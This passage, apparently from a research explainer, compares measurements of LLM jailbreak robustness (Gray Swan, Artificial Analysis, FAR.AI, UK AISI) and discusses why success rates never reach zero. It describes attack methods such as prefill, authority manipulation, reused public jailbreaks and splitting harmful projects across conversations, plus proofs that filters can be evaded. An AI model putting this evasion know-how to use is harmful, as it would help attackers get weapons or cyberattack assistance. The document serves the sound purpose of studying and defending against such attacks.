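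The lowest rates in each year are also hard to compare, because the 2025 rate is per chat and the 2026 rate is per message. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had the lowest rate, with 1,636 breaks in 112,513 chats, or 1.45%. In 2026, GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest, at 0.3%. If the 2025 chats averaged five messages, the change of unit would explain almost all of this nearly fivefold drop.

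Models may still have become much harder to break. Gray Swan (2024) reported 10,000 submitted jailbreaks from about 100,000 attempts in its first contest, though the judges may not have accepted every submission. Fredrikson told Kahn that some open models in that contest fell within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled participants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. Fredrikson says developers have since made their models substantially more robust.

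The published break rates can't confirm this, because the tasks and participants changed along with the models. A better test would put an old model and a new one in the same contest, hide their names, and count attempts the same way for both.

### One attempt at chemical and biological requests

Two of the tracker's benchmarks test how well safeguards stop models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan has run both on 54 models, using single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. The score is the chance that one attempt breaks the model, or ASR@1. Some of the jailbreaks take several turns, so an attempt here is presumably a whole attack, not a single message as in the November contest.

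These are the scores in three of the newest reports, all from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gemini 4 Neon's rate is about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's on the chemical benchmark and about twice as high on the biological one. Comparing a model's rates across the two benchmarks is less reliable, because a higher rate on biology could just mean that the attacks or requests in that benchmark were harder to resist.

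InternetUA reports that Gray Swan also found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. A one-attempt score doesn't measure how much they weaken. If attempts are independent, Astra's break rate on chemical requests, 1.4% for one attempt, could be anywhere from 1.4% to 19% after 15 attempts, depending on how evenly the chance of a break is spread across requests. For Neon, the range is 5.7% to 59%. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from the one-attempt scores which model would do better against someone who tried 15 times.

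The tracker's benchmark for prompt injection does give rates for repeated attacks. The chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed was 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 2.3%, although a different Gemini 4 model was well behind OpenAI's two models on chemical and biological requests. A buyer worried about hijacked agents might reasonably choose a different model than a buyer worried about weapons.

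Rates over several attempts are easy to misread. The 94.3% reported for Nemotron is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Faisal describes it as successful attacks in 94.3% of 15 attempts, which would wrongly mean that about 14 succeeded. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 17% chance for each would be enough to produce the 94.3% figure.

### An index that also counts harmless requests

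Break rates don't count false refusals, so a model with a low rate may also refuse many harmless requests. On the day Gray Swan launched its tracker, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a Safety Index that accounts for false refusals. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index tests models on harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. It combines the share of harmful requests they refuse with the share of harmless ones they answer, and gives more weight to the refusals.

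This can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 93% and answers 95%. The first is better if only jailbreaks matter. With refusals counting twice as much as answers in a simple average, the first scores 86 and the second about 94. (The two-to-one weighting is only an illustration.)

The index combines five evaluations. Four are versions of public tests, and the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is Artificial Analysis's own test of whether models still refuse under common jailbreak techniques. Those techniques are easier to resist than attacks from the Arena's participants, who can watch a model's responses and change their approach. Artificial Analysis describes the index as a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated techniques.

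The index's requests also differ, covering only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This should avoid many of the disputes over mild or ambiguous requests that affected older suites. But a good score is weak evidence of how a model handles requests that could be either legitimate or harmful, such as many of the cybersecurity requests that Anthropic's filters classify.

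For these reasons, the index and Gray Swan's contest could rank the same models quite differently without either being wrong. If they agreed, that would be useful evidence because their methods differ, though the two projects aren't completely separate. Gray Swan supported the list of risks that Artificial Analysis published alongside the index, and the list's five broad areas closely match the five general risk areas on Gray Swan's tracker.

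Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. Testing without classifiers is realistic for an attacker who downloads the model, since they can leave the classifiers out. It is less relevant to a company that plans to run an open model for its employees with classifiers, which could block some of the attacks that succeeded in the test.

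## FAR.AI's leaderboard and the cost of finding a jailbreak

Break rates show how often attacks succeed, but not what an attacker would have to spend to find one that works reliably. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, estimated that cost for four leading models in July 2026. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, gives these results:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
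|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

### How FAR.AI searched

FAR.AI started with 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500. FAR.AI left out attacks like GCG, which search repeatedly against the target model, because running them at this scale would have cost too much.

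The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. This standard is easier to meet than the one in Anthropic's first public test, where a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all ten requests.

Running all 1,500 combinations on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. FAR.AI saved most of that by testing in three stages, separately for each domain:

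1. Try the combination on eight requests, and continue if it works on at least four.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, and continue if it works on at least half.
3. Run it on all 72 requests, and count it as universal if it works on at least 54.

The first stage takes 60,000 attempts per model, and on a well-defended model almost no jailbreaks pass it. It rarely discards a good jailbreak, since one that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight.

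The judge is a bigger worry because it missed 33% of the real successes in biology, as an earlier section described. If it missed that share for every jailbreak, one that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and fail the test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models, but filtering is a more likely reason than the judge's errors. Strong jailbreaks could still pass the test, since ten of the expert's combinations were universal in biology for Grok 4.3, the previous version. All four providers blocked at least 80% of unaltered biology requests before the model responded, while Google and SpaceXAI blocked no unaltered requests about explosives.

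On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to any model or domain, so a tailored set might do better still. The expert and random searches succeeded most in the same domains, which suggests that the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently.

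FAR.AI also tested older models. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Grok 4.5 had none in biology, an improvement on Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3.

### What finding none means

Suppose a share p of all the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks for a model. The chance that n random combinations include none of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

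(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

With n = 1,000, the bound is 0.3%. FAR.AI can therefore say with 95% confidence that its method would identify fewer than 0.3% of the combinations as universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the pool contains 100 million combinations, this result is compatible with any number of universal jailbreaks from zero to about 300,000.

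The expert's 500 combinations can't be added to n because they aren't a random sample. They are still strong evidence, since the same 500 produced 385 universal jailbreaks on Grok.

The bound applies only to the pool of attacks that FAR.AI sampled from, and other attacks can still succeed. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had already found one for cyber requests after six hours of work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, so that jailbreak might no longer have worked when FAR.AI tested the model.

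Fable 5 is also vulnerable to other attacks, such as TAP, which succeeded against it in the red-team study discussed earlier. Those were individual successes, not necessarily a universal jailbreak, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's result.

The results also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, before Anthropic changed its biology filter in August, so the biology result applies to a filter that Anthropic no longer uses. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, including those in Gray Swan's November reports.

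### Where the $14,200 comes from

FAR.AI calculates the $58 and $278 averages by dividing the cost of the search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that the random search cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The average can't be calculated for a model if the search found none, because that would mean dividing by zero.

For those models FAR.AI uses a second method, which estimates what an attacker would spend to find just one. The imagined attacker goes through the combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests. Any that works on at least half gets a full test on 103 requests, and the attacker stops at the first one that passes. In simplified form,

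cost = (price per attempt) × (attempts per combination) × (combinations tried before one passes)

The number 103 comes from a standard calculation of the smallest test that wrongly accepts a jailbreak with a 75% success rate no more than 5% of the time, and correctly accepts one with an 85% success rate at least 80% of the time. The full formula also raises the cost when the successful combinations resemble each other, because the attacker then has fewer separate chances of finding something that works.

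With no successes, the last term in the formula would be infinite. FAR.AI replaces the zero with 3, the same number as in the bound above, which gives 1,000 / 3 ≈ 334 combinations. The technical report doesn't state the price per attempt, but the published figure fits if every combination gets the full test:

334 × 103 ≈ 34,400 attempts

$14,200 / 34,400 ≈ $0.41 per attempt

FAR.AI lists the same $14,200 for Grok and Gemini in biology, where it also found no jailbreak. It therefore seems to have used one price for all the models, although their developers charge different amounts.

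There is a problem with this lower bound. It is $14,200 whether or not the attacker starts with the eight-request check. For Grok in the chemical domain, that check cuts the estimated cost from $719 to $102. It should save even more on a well-defended model, where almost every combination would fail the check and cost only eight attempts. At the same price, the attacker would then spend

334 × 8 × $0.41 ≈ $1,100

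The $14,200 therefore appears to leave out a saving that the estimates for Grok and Gemini include. A fairer comparison uses the estimates without the check for every model. In the four domains where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks, these estimates are $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. Jailbreaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would still cost at least 15 times as much as jailbreaking Grok and at least twice as much as jailbreaking Gemini, but the data don't establish the "over a hundredfold" gap in FAR.AI's announcement. The ranking is more reliable because it stayed the same when FAR.AI varied the settings in its formula.

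"At least" refers to the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak. That average is $14,200 if exactly 0.3% of combinations work on the model, and higher if fewer work. At 0.3%, about 63% of attackers would find a universal jailbreak before spending $14,200, because a few very long searches pull the average up.

The choice of method can change which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the launch announcement, puts the cost of finding a jailbreak for Grok in the cyber domain at $24 and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. The second method puts that cost at $206, the highest of the four domains where FAR.AI found a jailbreak. Anyone citing a cost per jailbreak should therefore say how it was calculated.

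### Models that refuse almost every direct request

A model can refuse nearly all direct harmful requests and still be very easy to jailbreak. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Moonshot's open-weight model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests. Using the same short attack for every request raised the rate to as much as 99.4%.

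The result was similar for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight Chinese model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that it blocked every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's own service:

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | 100% | 15 minutes |
| Authority manipulation | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
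| Response prefill | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

In individual domains, the rates ranged from 98% to 100%. The attack that took the least time reused a public jailbreak for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, without any changes, and it did at least as well as the others. Struppek and colleagues also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the jailbreak tax was small.

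A buyer who tested either model, or any of the four on FAR.AI's leaderboard, with direct requests alone would have concluded that it was very safe. With no attack and ten tries at each of the 360 requests, Fable 5 gave harmful help on none, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Grok on 15. But the random search found 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers can limit the harm from a model by making it less capable of causing harm, as well as by having it refuse requests. Moonshot also cut hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. If that worked, attackers would get less useful help with cyberattacks from a jailbreak, even one with a success rate of 99.4%. The previous version, Kimi K3, was already behind the most capable US models, completing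 an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with their 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

### Expert time as a measure

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak has to get answers about as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, and press coverage of GPT-5.5 adds a more recent figure:

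| System | Type of request | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | Biological | 10 minutes |
| System released six months later | Biological | over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Cyber | 6 hours |

The second system took about 40 times as long to break as the first. Some of that difference could be luck, since each figure comes from one search. But if both systems were equally hard to break, and a search had the same chance of succeeding in any minute, the chance of a difference at least this large would be under 5%. The second system was probably harder to break, but how much harder is very uncertain.

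AISI doesn't name the systems, so the comparison doesn't show that one company improved its safeguards 40-fold. The experts' task also differed, because they could break the first system with a publicly known vulnerability but had to invent a new attack for the second. If somebody published that attack, the next person might need only minutes to break the second system, at least until the developer blocked the attack.

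Progress was also uneven. AISI found that basic public jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology. Developers' effort seemed to matter more than the model's general ability. In data from the 2025 contest with Gray Swan, differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. By the time the report came out, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The report covers two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

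OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 with what its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes as the company's strongest safeguards so far. AISI's jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI supplied, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then made several updates, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

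The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 is for cyber requests, while the earlier seven-hour figure is for biology, so the lower number doesn't mean that safeguards had got worse. Cyber safeguards had generally been weaker, so six hours may even have been an improvement. Confirming that would require a comparable cyber figure for an earlier model.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026) describes AISI's latest tests, with the models' cyber safeguards turned off. Both models broke into a simulated company network that AISI calls its hardest so far. The tests show what the safeguards have to protect, but they don't update the measure of how long an expert would need to get past those safeguards.

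### How useful cost is as a yardstick

One big advantage of cost over attack success rates is that it allows comparisons between very different methods. At an assumed $100 an hour, AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 would have cost $600 in labour. FAR.AI's random search on the same model found nothing, and at even two cents an attempt, its first stage alone would have cost more than $600. An attacker who could find an expert willing to help would therefore choose the expert over random search.

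A lower bound on the cost of one method isn't a lower bound on the cost of breaking a model, because an attacker can use whichever method is cheapest. The $14,200 applies to random search through one pool of techniques, and a skilled person or an adaptive attack might succeed for much less. An upper bound from one method does hold for the model. If random search can break Grok for $58, the cheapest attack costs $58 or less for anyone with the same tools.

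However, most people don't have FAR.AI's tools. FAR.AI built software to combine and test the techniques, and its estimates leave out the cost of building it and the risk of an account ban.

In FAR.AI's formula, the cost of finding a jailbreak is proportional to the price per attempt, so a developer that halved its prices would appear half as secure even if its safeguards hadn't changed. Comparisons over time should use a fixed price or also report the number of attempts. The hours of expert time needed don't depend on what developers charge, but they may fall as experts get better tools.

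Sharing a jailbreak can make the cost of finding it very small for each user. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find, that is $14.20 each. People who copied the public jailbreak for DeepSeek paid nothing to find it. How much sharing matters depends on how long the jailbreak keeps working. A company that hosts its own model can block a jailbreak once it learns of it, so the next attackers have to pay to find another. Nobody can block a jailbreak on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

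Attackers also differ too much in skill for one price to apply to all of them. On Grok 4.5, someone picking combinations at random would need about 16 tries on average to find a universal jailbreak, while FAR.AI's expert would need one or two. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its experts did to develop a similar attack. A developer worried about both skilled and unskilled attackers therefore needs both FAR.AI's price, which fits an unskilled attacker with good software, and AISI's figure in hours, which fits a skilled one.

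The cost of a jailbreak has to be weighed against what an attacker gets for it. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or how much they would help someone cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum's severity ratings, which Ferreira reported in November, cover part of this gap by grading how much capability a jailbreak adds. A $58 jailbreak of a model that can give little help with weapons could matter less than a $14,200 jailbreak of one that can give a great deal. But if two models are equally capable, an attacker will choose the one that is cheaper to break, and spending more on safeguards for the better-protected model does little to stop that attacker while the other is still available.

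## Why measured rates fall but do not reach zero

Some jailbreaks still succeed because developers have not adopted known defences. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, publicly described defences that other companies already use could have prevented the jailbreaks it reports for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the testers broke every frontier model they tried, even though better safeguards had made this much harder.

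There are five main explanations for why measured rates do not reach zero. Training may only suppress harmful behaviour rather than remove it. Filters may have to miss some attacks to avoid blocking harmless requests, and some harmful inputs may be impossible for a filter to recognise. Attackers may try methods that defenders haven't tested. Judges may also count failed attacks as successes. Several of these explanations can be true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions.

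### Behaviour that training suppresses

If training makes a harmful answer unlikely but not impossible, repeating a request often enough should eventually produce one, even without a jailbreak. Llama 2 gave no harmful answers when Nguyen and colleagues sent each unaltered request once, but it answered half of them at least once when each was sent 100 times, according to their Qwen3 judge. They call this "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

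Repeating a request is less effective against newer models. Claude Fable 5 gave no harmful help in ten attempts at each of 360 direct requests. Kimi K3.1 Pro helped with only 0.3% of direct requests, but a short attack raised the rate to as much as 99.4%. Kimi could still give harmful help, but attackers had to change the input to get it.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of why changing the input can have such a large effect. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

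P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model reads a prompt. Safety training makes α small. The prompt then changes the weights, because it is evidence about which source is more likely to be writing:

odds of P₋ after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

The theory assumes that the two sources stay distinguishable, meaning that each sentence drawn from P₋ multiplies the odds of P₋ by at least about e^β on average, for some fixed β above zero. Suppose the starting weight of P₋, α, is one in 100 million and β is 5, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. The weight of P₋ is then about 3% after three sentences, 83% after four and 99.9% after five.

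The main theorem uses a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assumes that P₋ has an average score of γ or lower after any prompt, where γ is negative. Some prompt will then bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero, and it needs a length of only

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) sentences

With the same α and β and ε = 0.01, this is about five sentences. Making P₋ a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences. Choosing the best-behaved of n responses adds ln(n)/β, which is less than one sentence for n = 100. If the assumptions hold, a developer can make bad behaviour extremely rare on ordinary inputs but still gain little protection against a well-chosen input.

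Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat. The model took on the bad behaviour after about three sentences, and a standing instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. However, they tested traits such as agreeableness, not dangerous requests. They also couldn't extract P₋ from a real model, so they used a separately trained copy instead.

The theorem may not apply to real systems. Nobody has shown that a commercial model contains a source that would answer weapons questions consistently badly or consistently well, whatever the prompt. The score also covers only the next sentence, while an attacker may need pages of correct instructions. And the theorem is about a model on its own. The proof uses prompts that P₋ is much more likely to generate than P₊, and a separate filter could be trained to recognise that difference. The theory therefore fits Kimi's jump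 from 0.3% to 99.4% better than it fits attacks on a model behind strong classifiers.

It also fits the later tests of circuit breakers, which change a model's internal representations. This should go deeper than ordinary refusal training, but the adaptive attacks showed that the model could still give harmful answers.

### Missed attacks and false refusals

A filter scores each input and blocks those above a threshold. If the scores of harmful and harmless inputs overlap, lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests.

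Suppose harmless inputs have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0, harmful ones have a mean of 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold t,

share of attacks missed = Φ(t − 4)

share of harmless requests refused = 1 − Φ(t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. To miss only 1% of attacks, the filter needs a threshold of about 1.67, and it then refuses about 5% of harmless requests. The table adds stricter targets and filters that separate the two groups better:

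| Attacks missed | False refusals, 4 standard deviations apart | 5 apart | 6 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 39% | 10% | 1.1% |

With the first filter, cutting the jailbreak success rate from 1% to 0.01% means refusing more than a third of harmless requests. Attackers can also offset each tenfold cut by making ten times as many attempts, as an earlier section showed.

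The example also shows why Anthropic couldn't safely have cut its biology fallbacks by 85% just by raising the threshold. If the first filter started with 18% false refusals, an 85% cut would reduce them to 2.7%, but missed attacks would rise from 0.1% to 1.9%. This trade-off is strict only for a single filter with fixed scores. A better filter can separate the scores of attacks and harmless requests more widely, and Anthropic's newer classifier designs improved on both measures.

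In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the Llama Guard filters blocked almost no harmless prompts but missed 78% to 96% of harmful ones. Qwen3Guard had the best balance, missing 18% of harmful prompts and blocking 9% of harmless ones. If its scores were normally distributed as in the example, the average scores for harmful and harmless prompts would be only about 2.3 standard deviations apart. The paper suggests that current designs may be fundamentally limited, which a comparison of existing filters can't establish.

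The apparent size of the trade-off also depends on the test. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that a filter called Jev gave AdvBench requests an average harmfulness score of 0.98. The average was 0.87 for the harmful requests in another set, XSTest, and 0.14 for the harmless ones. Changing the filter's threshold made little difference on AdvBench, but a more permissive threshold let through many more of the harmful XSTest requests. Someone who tested only on AdvBench might conclude that relaxing the filter would let through few additional harmful requests.

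### When the text doesn't reveal the harm

If a security professional and a criminal send exactly the same message, a filter that reads only the message cannot tell which request is harmful. For such messages, the share of harmful ones it misses and the share of harmless ones it refuses always add up to 100%. If it blocks 70% of them, for example, it misses 30% of the harmful ones and refuses 70% of the harmless ones.

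People disagree about such requests too. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) asked participants about seven of them. 12.6% were inclined to refuse the one related to gaslighting, compared with 34.7% for cyberattacks and 66.3% for bomb-making. The paper does not claim that the trade-off is unavoidable, since a model can sometimes give a limited answer that is useful and safe.

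*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) proposes training models to leave out details that would make an answer dangerous. Such a model might explain a biology topic only in general terms. Another option is to find out who is asking, though Anthropic says it needs better ways to do this.

Harm can also depend on how someone combines several answers. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that a user could get harmless parts of a harmful project in separate conversations and put them together. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't detect the whole project. The user needs to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, so this helps experts more than novices. Most jailbreak tests treat each request as one harmful goal and judge the response on its own, so a model could have a jailbreak success rate of zero in those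 tests and still help with such a project.

### What the limits on filtering prove

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that perfect filtering is impossible under certain conditions. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is acceptable, so a perfect filter for malicious code can't exist. As they acknowledge, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. It also doesn't establish how often a filter must be wrong, so a filter could still have a very low error rate on the programs people actually write.

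Their second result covers filters that read only the model's output, and it holds for texts of limited length. It has three main assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user specifies.
- The user may know how to reverse it, but the filter doesn't.
- A forbidden text is still forbidden after a transformation that its reader can reverse.

Any acceptable-looking output could then be a transformed version of a forbidden one. A filter can exclude every forbidden text only by blocking everything, and the only other consistent rule is to allow everything.

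This result does not apply to filters that also read the user's instructions, and Glukhov and colleagues did not consider filters that use the model's internal state. Anthropic's 2026 filters use both the instructions and the internal state.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter that runs much faster than the model it protects can distinguish from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but can't be solved without a set amount of computation. The harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't.

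A similar result has been proved for output filters, even ones with more computing power than the model. This time both the model and the definition of harm are specially constructed, so that whether an output is harmful depends on a hidden message.

Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof is contrived, but they point out that flaws which looked artificial in cryptography have later led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a project on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a good reason not to promise that an external filter will stop everything. But the proof shows only that some model defeats all fast filters, not that Claude or GPT does, and it doesn't cover filters with access to the model's internals.

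These proofs predict that some attacks will be readable to the model but not to the filter. The attacks on Anthropic's 2025 filters partly fit this prediction, since some worked by disguising the output. But the attacks also carried a large jailbreak tax, so hiding a request from a filter can make the answer worse. None of the proofs predicts a particular success rate, and all the rates measured so far can be explained without cryptography.

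### Inputs that nobody has tested

Developers can test only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible inputs of 100 tokens, though nearly all of them are gibberish. A test with no failures is evidence of a low failure rate on similar inputs, but attackers can try different ones.

Suppose a filter misses one in a million of the attacks in a developer's test, but one in ten attacks of a kind nobody has thought of. A million more tests of the first kind would make the filter look excellent without revealing this weakness, and an attacker who discovered the second kind would need only about ten attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a related distinction between gaps in the evidence that close with more data and gaps that don't.

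If this explanation is right, defences should do well against attacks their designers knew about and worse against attackers who can adapt. As NIST puts it, real adversaries "continuously seek out new attacks" and tailor them to particular defences. The cases fit this well:

- Adaptive attacks broke most of the defences that had reported rates near zero.
- The classifier in *Rapid Response* did better on known attacks than on modified versions.
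- Government experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, while FAR.AI's combinations of known techniques produced none.

This explanation is compatible with the idea that training only suppresses behaviour. An attacker's search can succeed only if the model can still give harmful help, and a model with that ability may look safe until somebody finds the right input. The evidence for the untested-inputs explanation is stronger than the evidence for the mixture theory, because it doesn't depend on how a model represents bad behaviour.

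### Errors in judging

A judge's false positives can produce a measured success rate above zero even if every attack fails. If false positives account for all the remaining successes, people who read those responses should find that the attacks failed.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) gave filters around several models increasing amounts of computation. The measured rate of harmful responses fell and then levelled off above zero for every model, which they interpret as evidence that some harm persists. But they used a keyword rule to decide which responses were harmful, and such a rule will count some harmless responses as harmful however good the filter is. These errors may explain much of the remaining measured rate.

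The wrong kind of judge can greatly inflate a success rate. *Depth, Not Breadth* compared a guard model, which classifies content as safe or unsafe, with a judge that checks whether the response completes the task. It found that using the guard model inflated apparent success by 41% to 68% on some attacks.

Judge error can't explain the high rates for Best-of-N or for the adaptive attacks on published defences, because people checked those successes. It is also unlikely to explain the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found. FAR.AI's judges had their highest false positive rate, 7.6%, on chemical requests, so a jailbreak that never worked would appear to succeed on about 8% of those requests, far below the 75% needed to count as universal. Judge error could much more plausibly explain a model's measured rate of 0.3%.

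### Could the rate reach zero?

A certified defence has a mathematical guarantee against some restricted kinds of attack. Erase-and-Check, one of the defences in the August 2026 audit, can guarantee protection against short additions to the end of a request. It removes tokens from the end one at a time, up to a limit d, and runs a filter on the original input and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the defence blocks the input.

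If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions the filter checks is the original request. The attack therefore fails whenever the filter recognises the original request as harmful. If the filter recognises 99% of harmful requests in their original form, no attack of this kind can succeed on more than 1% of them, however many attempts the attacker makes.

This is much stronger than a low rate in a test, because it covers attacks that nobody has tried. But it doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request or adds more than d tokens. It also raises false refusals, since each harmless input has to pass d + 1 checks. If each check had a 1% false positive rate and errors were independent, an allowance of 20 tokens would lead to refusals of 19% of harmless inputs. (Errors on similar texts tend to occur together, so the real figure would probably be lower.)

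Another approach is to remove dangerous information from the training data, because a jailbreak can't retrieve information the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters and presents it as a safeguard for open-weight models, whose users can remove refusal training or any filters.

The evidence is limited to small models without instruction training. *Deep Ignorance* also acknowledges that stronger attacks might get more out of the models, and that removing so much data could have side effects that standard tests miss. A model that lacks the information may still be able to use it if a user or search tool supplies it. More capable models might also work some of it out from what they know.

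Finally, an attack can be possible but too expensive to be worthwhile. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

c / p

If each attempt costs $1 and has a 0.01% chance of success, a successful jailbreak costs $10,000 on average. This would deter most people who want help with a scam, but not a government that wants a weapon. Attackers can also differ greatly in skill, so an expert might pay far less than the average.

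Better training, better filters and certified defences can lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. Account bans don't change that chance, but they lower the success rate over many attempts by stopping attackers early. Making attacks take more time or money has the same effect if attackers give up. A more accurate judge changes the measured rate without changing how safe the model is.

Removing knowledge from a model mainly reduces the harm from a successful jailbreak. A model that always complies but lacks the knowledge to help has a 100% success rate if the judge counts compliance, and a rate near zero if the judge checks whether the answer would help. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be partly in this position for cyberattacks, since Moonshot reduced its hacking data. Limited answers to dual-use requests also reduce the harm, but a judge that looks only for refusals would wrongly count them as successful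 jailbreaks.

### The cases side by side

The last column gives the explanations that best fit each case.

| Case | What was counted | Budget | Result | What could explain the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Exploitation and GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat | Requests with a successful response | 392 responses; 500 optimisation steps and one response | 89%; 31% | Suppressed behaviour that reappears with repeated attempts |
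| Eight attacks tested by Nguyen and colleagues | Requests judged successful, averaged over attacks and models | Up to 25 responses per request, plus optimisation for some attacks | 68.3% with keywords, 20.0% with the classifier, 26.8% with Qwen3 | Judge error for much of the keyword rate; suppressed behaviour for some of the rest |
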